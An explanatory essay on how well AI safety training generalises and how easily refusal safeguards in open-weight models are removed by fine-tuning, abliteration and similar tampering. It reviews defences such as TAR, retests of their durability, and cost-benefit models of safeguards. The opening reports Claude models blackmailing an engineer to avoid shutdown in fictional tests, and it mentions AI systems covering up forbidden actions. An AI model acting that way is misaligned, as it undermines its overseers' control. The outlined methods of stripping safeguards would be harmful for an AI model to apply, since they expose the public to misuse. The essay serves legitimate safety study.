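Safety training can show a model only a small sample of the situations it will meet, so its value depends on how far the lessons carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a case at Anthropic in which the lessons did not carry over. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers concluded that the training had not covered such situations, and that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

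Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same result with 3 million tokens of a different kind of example as with 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In the different examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the AI doesn't face the dilemma itself. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score without improving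 other results as much.

Before training a base model to converse, Kutasov and colleagues also trained it on documents about Claude's values and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour.

Other work also finds that earlier training affects what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models trained on documents about their intended values. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to pretraining improved a model's initial tendencies, complemented later safety training and had little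 effect on general abilities.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, an interpretability researcher at the same company gave a less hopeful account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His post explains a choice of research topics and is not a controlled experiment, but it draws on a wider range of situations than the three kinds of fictional dilemma in *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalised poorly, and they selected the methods that did better.

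Training that carries over to many situations can still produce a safeguard that is easy to remove. Refusal carries over to most of the languages a model knows well, yet erasing one direction weakens it in all of them. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour survived further training by a developer who wanted to keep it. They didn't test whether it survived attempts to remove it, and outsiders can't test this on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights.

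## Retraining: a change that needs no map of the safeguard

A cracker has to find the deciding instruction before changing it, and abliteration similarly requires finding the refusal direction first. Fine-tuning needs no such search, because the person doing it supplies examples of the answers they want and the training procedure computes the changes to the weights. A safeguard that is hard to find may therefore be no harder than others to remove by fine-tuning.

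### Training towards a result

At each step of training, a program measures how far the model's answers are from the wanted ones. This number is called the loss, $L$. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the directions that lower it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $\nabla L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. Computing the update doesn't require knowing what any weight does.

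Retraining works because a network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so the slopes indicate which way to adjust the weights. Machine code has no such slopes, since changing one bit of an instruction usually produces a different instruction, and a nearly correct serial number fails just as completely as an entirely wrong one. A cracker has to understand something about the program, whereas retraining requires only examples and computing power.

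Spreading a safeguard over many weights can even make it easier to train away. In the earlier example, a hundred equal parts add up to 2, and the model refuses as long as their sum stays above 1. Someone deleting parts has to remove 50 to stop the refusals. If the parts are single weights, training only has to lower each one by 0.01, and it changes all hundred in the same step. A real network is not a simple sum, but the example helps explain why freezing two thirds of a model's weights did so little to preserve refusal.

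In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that small amounts of fine-tuning weakened the refusals of safety-trained models, even when the training examples were harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this creates two risks. People may remove the safeguards deliberately, or a business may weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to an ordinary task, then offer the result to the public. Software has no real equivalent of the second risk, since changing a program's colour scheme does not disable its licence check.

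### Practising against an attacker

If ordinary refusal doesn't survive retraining, a developer can try to train a safeguard that does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, as an attacker would.
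2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that a copy attacked in the same way would be safer, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

In symbols, the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average harm that remains possible after a simulated attack, the second is the damage to ordinary behaviour, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each one counts.

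The third step is difficult because the defender has to know how changing the starting weights would affect the result of a whole training run. Tamirisa and colleagues use an approximation. If an attack moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + d$, they calculate which small change would make the model at $\theta + d$ safer, and apply that change to $\theta$. This treats $d$ as fixed, although changing $\theta$ would also change $d$ somewhat.

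The researchers first trained the model to make the simulated attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. The model learned to produce enormous errors at the start of an attack, but the errors soon fell. The method worked better when the researchers instead trained the model so that the attacked copy would spread its probability evenly over the possible next words.

TAR was tested mainly as a way to withhold knowledge, with multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores after tampering are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

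| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Four other defences, after tampering | 61.3–66.0% | 44.3–47.5% | 41.3–42.2% |
| TAR, before tampering | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after tampering | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge without a defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

By these figures, tampering largely undid the other defences and barely affected TAR. But TAR also made the models worse at unrelated subjects, where their advantage over guessing shrank by between 17 and 30%.

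TAR protected refusal much less well than it had seemed to protect withheld knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR-trained model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. The TAR-trained model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### The same test, run five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR's protection of biology knowledge. They also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They did not retest TAR's version for refusal, because Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only a marginal effect for it. They tested each defence only against the kind of attacker it was meant to resist.

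Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, running each five times and changing only the random choices made during training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. Similarly, in some tests of RepNoise, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

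An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, this is 83%. A defence that usually stops a single attempt can therefore still fail against repeated ones, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can retry as freely as a cracker can restart a program.

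Small differences in the researchers' training procedure also changed the verdict, as did the question format. An early version of the TAR model scored near chance in the standard format but above 45% in another. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also lost more ability on a wider set of tasks than the original tests had suggested, and it answered some harmful requests that the model had refused before TAR.

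Averaging the results obscured some of the failures. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one approach. Two of the 28 were of a type that the original researchers had already found to defeat the defence. If 26 attacks left a score of 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. The defence would appear successful, although an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that worked.

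The retest also raised doubts about whether TAR had removed the knowledge. Much of it came back when Qi and colleagues trained the model on text that TAR was designed to leave alone. They argue that text that did not contain the knowledge could not have restored it if it had been gone. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had never learned the restricted material, did not regain it from harmless text. TAR therefore seems to have worked more like a check that blocks a function still in the program than like a version of the program built without that function.

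Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still make attacks harder, and that it would be useful just to stop well-meaning users from weakening safeguards by accident. They object to claims broader than the tests behind them, and compare the problem to rating a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a specified set of tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack, so a buyer can plan for those limits.

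### Tampering as a stress test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes using tampering to test models, much as engineers test a building's design against loads well above those they expect in use. Testers who only type requests into a model learn about the failures they happen to trigger, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower limit on how badly the model could behave. Changing the model itself may reveal abilities that a request could also bring out, but for which nobody has yet found the right wording.

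Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of one model, trained with eight methods for suppressing knowledge of hazardous biology. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five using only the wording of requests and six changing the model. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best wording attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a wording attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. Tampering with the model therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what users could extract by wording alone. The method is also useful for closed models, because a company can tamper with its own weights even if customers can't.

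The estimate can fail, as the five exceptions show, and every version came from the same original model. Che and colleagues also tested nine models trained to refuse or to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to match or beat attacks based on wording, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicts success with the other.

To compare the methods, the researchers used a score that subtracts lost usefulness from suppressed knowledge:

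$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{fall in hazardous knowledge}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{\text{original hazardous knowledge} - \text{chance}}$$

The best method scored 0.96, where a perfect one would score 1. It reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, which gives $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. The most effective tampering then raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 0.66, restoring almost all the suppressed knowledge.

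TAR resisted tampering best, with accuracy rising only from 0.28 to 0.36. But its conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and Che and colleagues report that its models often struggled with basic fluency. Its overall score was 0.09. Che and colleagues trained the attacked models for much less time than Qi and colleagues did, which may be why their attacks recovered less of the knowledge TAR had suppressed.

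Recent work has found similar problems with newer defences. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of tests applied to 21 open-weight models, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers choose different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built to withstand harmful fine-tuning failed against simpler, well-known methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it.

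Even for fine-tuning alone, testing a defence at only one point in training can mislead. Suppose two defences both hold after 100 training steps, but one fails at 110 and the other at 10,000. A test that stops at 100 would rate them equally. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts 15 defences into types, tests six of them, and tracks both harmfulness and general ability as training continues. The resulting curves show how much work an attacker must do to break a defence and how useful the model still is at that point. This is closer to the rating on a safe, which measures how long the safe resists attack.

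### The case against, and a condition for

Sceptics doubt that any defence in the weights can stop a determined attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes stopping one as strictly harder than defending against cleverly worded requests. Anyone with the weights can also type requests, so a defence has to handle every attack available to an ordinary user and many more.

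A safeguard also cannot make misuse cost more than training a new model without safeguards. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who could spend a large fraction of the computing power used in pretraining. The cost of an attack may fall after the weights are public, when the developer can no longer improve the defence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that cost is almost the only obstacle for attackers who have an AI model to help with the engineering. It accepts that safeguards are improving, but calls the barriers "still frighteningly low".

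People who think removable safeguards are still useful can accept most of this. Software developers also gave up on perfect protection and tried to delay cracking instead. A safeguard that experts can remove may still stop people who would misuse a model only if doing so were easy.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when that is enough. His economic model compares releasing the same open-weight model with its default safeguards and with minimal restrictions. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will remove the safeguards, so the harm they do is the same in both cases and cancels out. The safeguards are worth having when

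$$\frac{\delta m - \beta f d + (b_G - b_O)}{\rho} + (I_O - I_G) > 0$$

The first term, $\delta m$, is the benefit, where $m$ is the yearly harm from casual misuse and $\delta$ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. The second is the loss to people who use the model for protection, such as a security researcher whose legitimate question the model refuses. Here $d$ is the defensive capability the model provides, $f$ is the fraction lost to such friction, and $\beta$ is how much harm each unit of that capability prevents. The term $b_G - b_O$ is the difference between other yearly benefits with and without safeguards. Dividing by the discount rate $\rho$ turns yearly amounts into a total, and $I_O - I_G$ is the difference in irreversible one-time losses.

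Commey's illustrative values show how the condition works. With $m$ and $\delta$ both at 0.62, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year. If $\beta$ is 1, friction reduces this benefit by 0.20, and other benefits are 0.06 lower. The remaining 0.13 a year is worth about 0.37 in total at a discount rate of 0.35, and the difference in one-time losses adds 0.14. The safeguards therefore have a net benefit of about 0.51, even though every skilled attacker has removed them.

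The answer depends heavily on $\delta$. The safeguards in this example deter 62% of casual misuse, and they would stop being worthwhile if they deterred less than about a third. That could happen if casual users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Russinovich reports that altered versions of essentially every popular open model appear publicly within days of its release. Many people may still use the official version out of habit or ignorance, but nobody has measured how many.

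Commey also compared these two policies with two more restrictive ones, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when he widened or narrowed the ranges of his assumptions. But they show that a safeguard that experts can easily remove can still be better than none under a wide range of conditions.

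### Judging a model as if its safeguards were gone

If a developer expects some users to remove the safeguards, tests of the model as released will understate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models also test a copy without safeguards. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{share of dangerous requests it answers} \times \text{accuracy on related knowledge questions}$$

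The safety gap is the difference in capability between the model with its safeguards and the model without them. Suppose a model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right, and answers 5% of dangerous requests with its safeguards and 90% without them. Multiplying accuracy by the share of requests answered gives a capability of 0.035 with safeguards and 0.63 without, so the gap is about 0.6.

In the two model families tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion weights, the gap grew with model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, so removing the same refusal makes more of it available. A safeguard that was good enough for a small model may therefore leave a much greater risk in its larger successor, even if the safeguard is no easier to remove.

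The gap is zero if a model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal, but also if a knowledgeable model answers every dangerous request before anyone tampers with it. Developers therefore need to report the model's dangerous capability before and after tampering, as well as the difference. A model that only guesses also gets 25% of four-choice questions right, so it appears to have some dangerous capability. A better test would use realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such collection, and publishing one could help attackers.

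In 2025, they found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models under this kind of pressure. Commey notes that OpenAI did fine-tune its gpt-oss models as an attacker might before releasing them later that year. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a developer should release weights only when credible evidence shows that it can manage the risks. They found no common standard for deciding this.

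The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that current ways of managing AI risks, for both closed and open models, are "improving but insufficient". It recommends no particular policy, but describes how several layers of protection can keep society from depending too much on any one. Some of these layers are outside the model. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Retraining a model does not affect this screening, because the screening runs on someone else's computer. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well such measures work against risks from AI.
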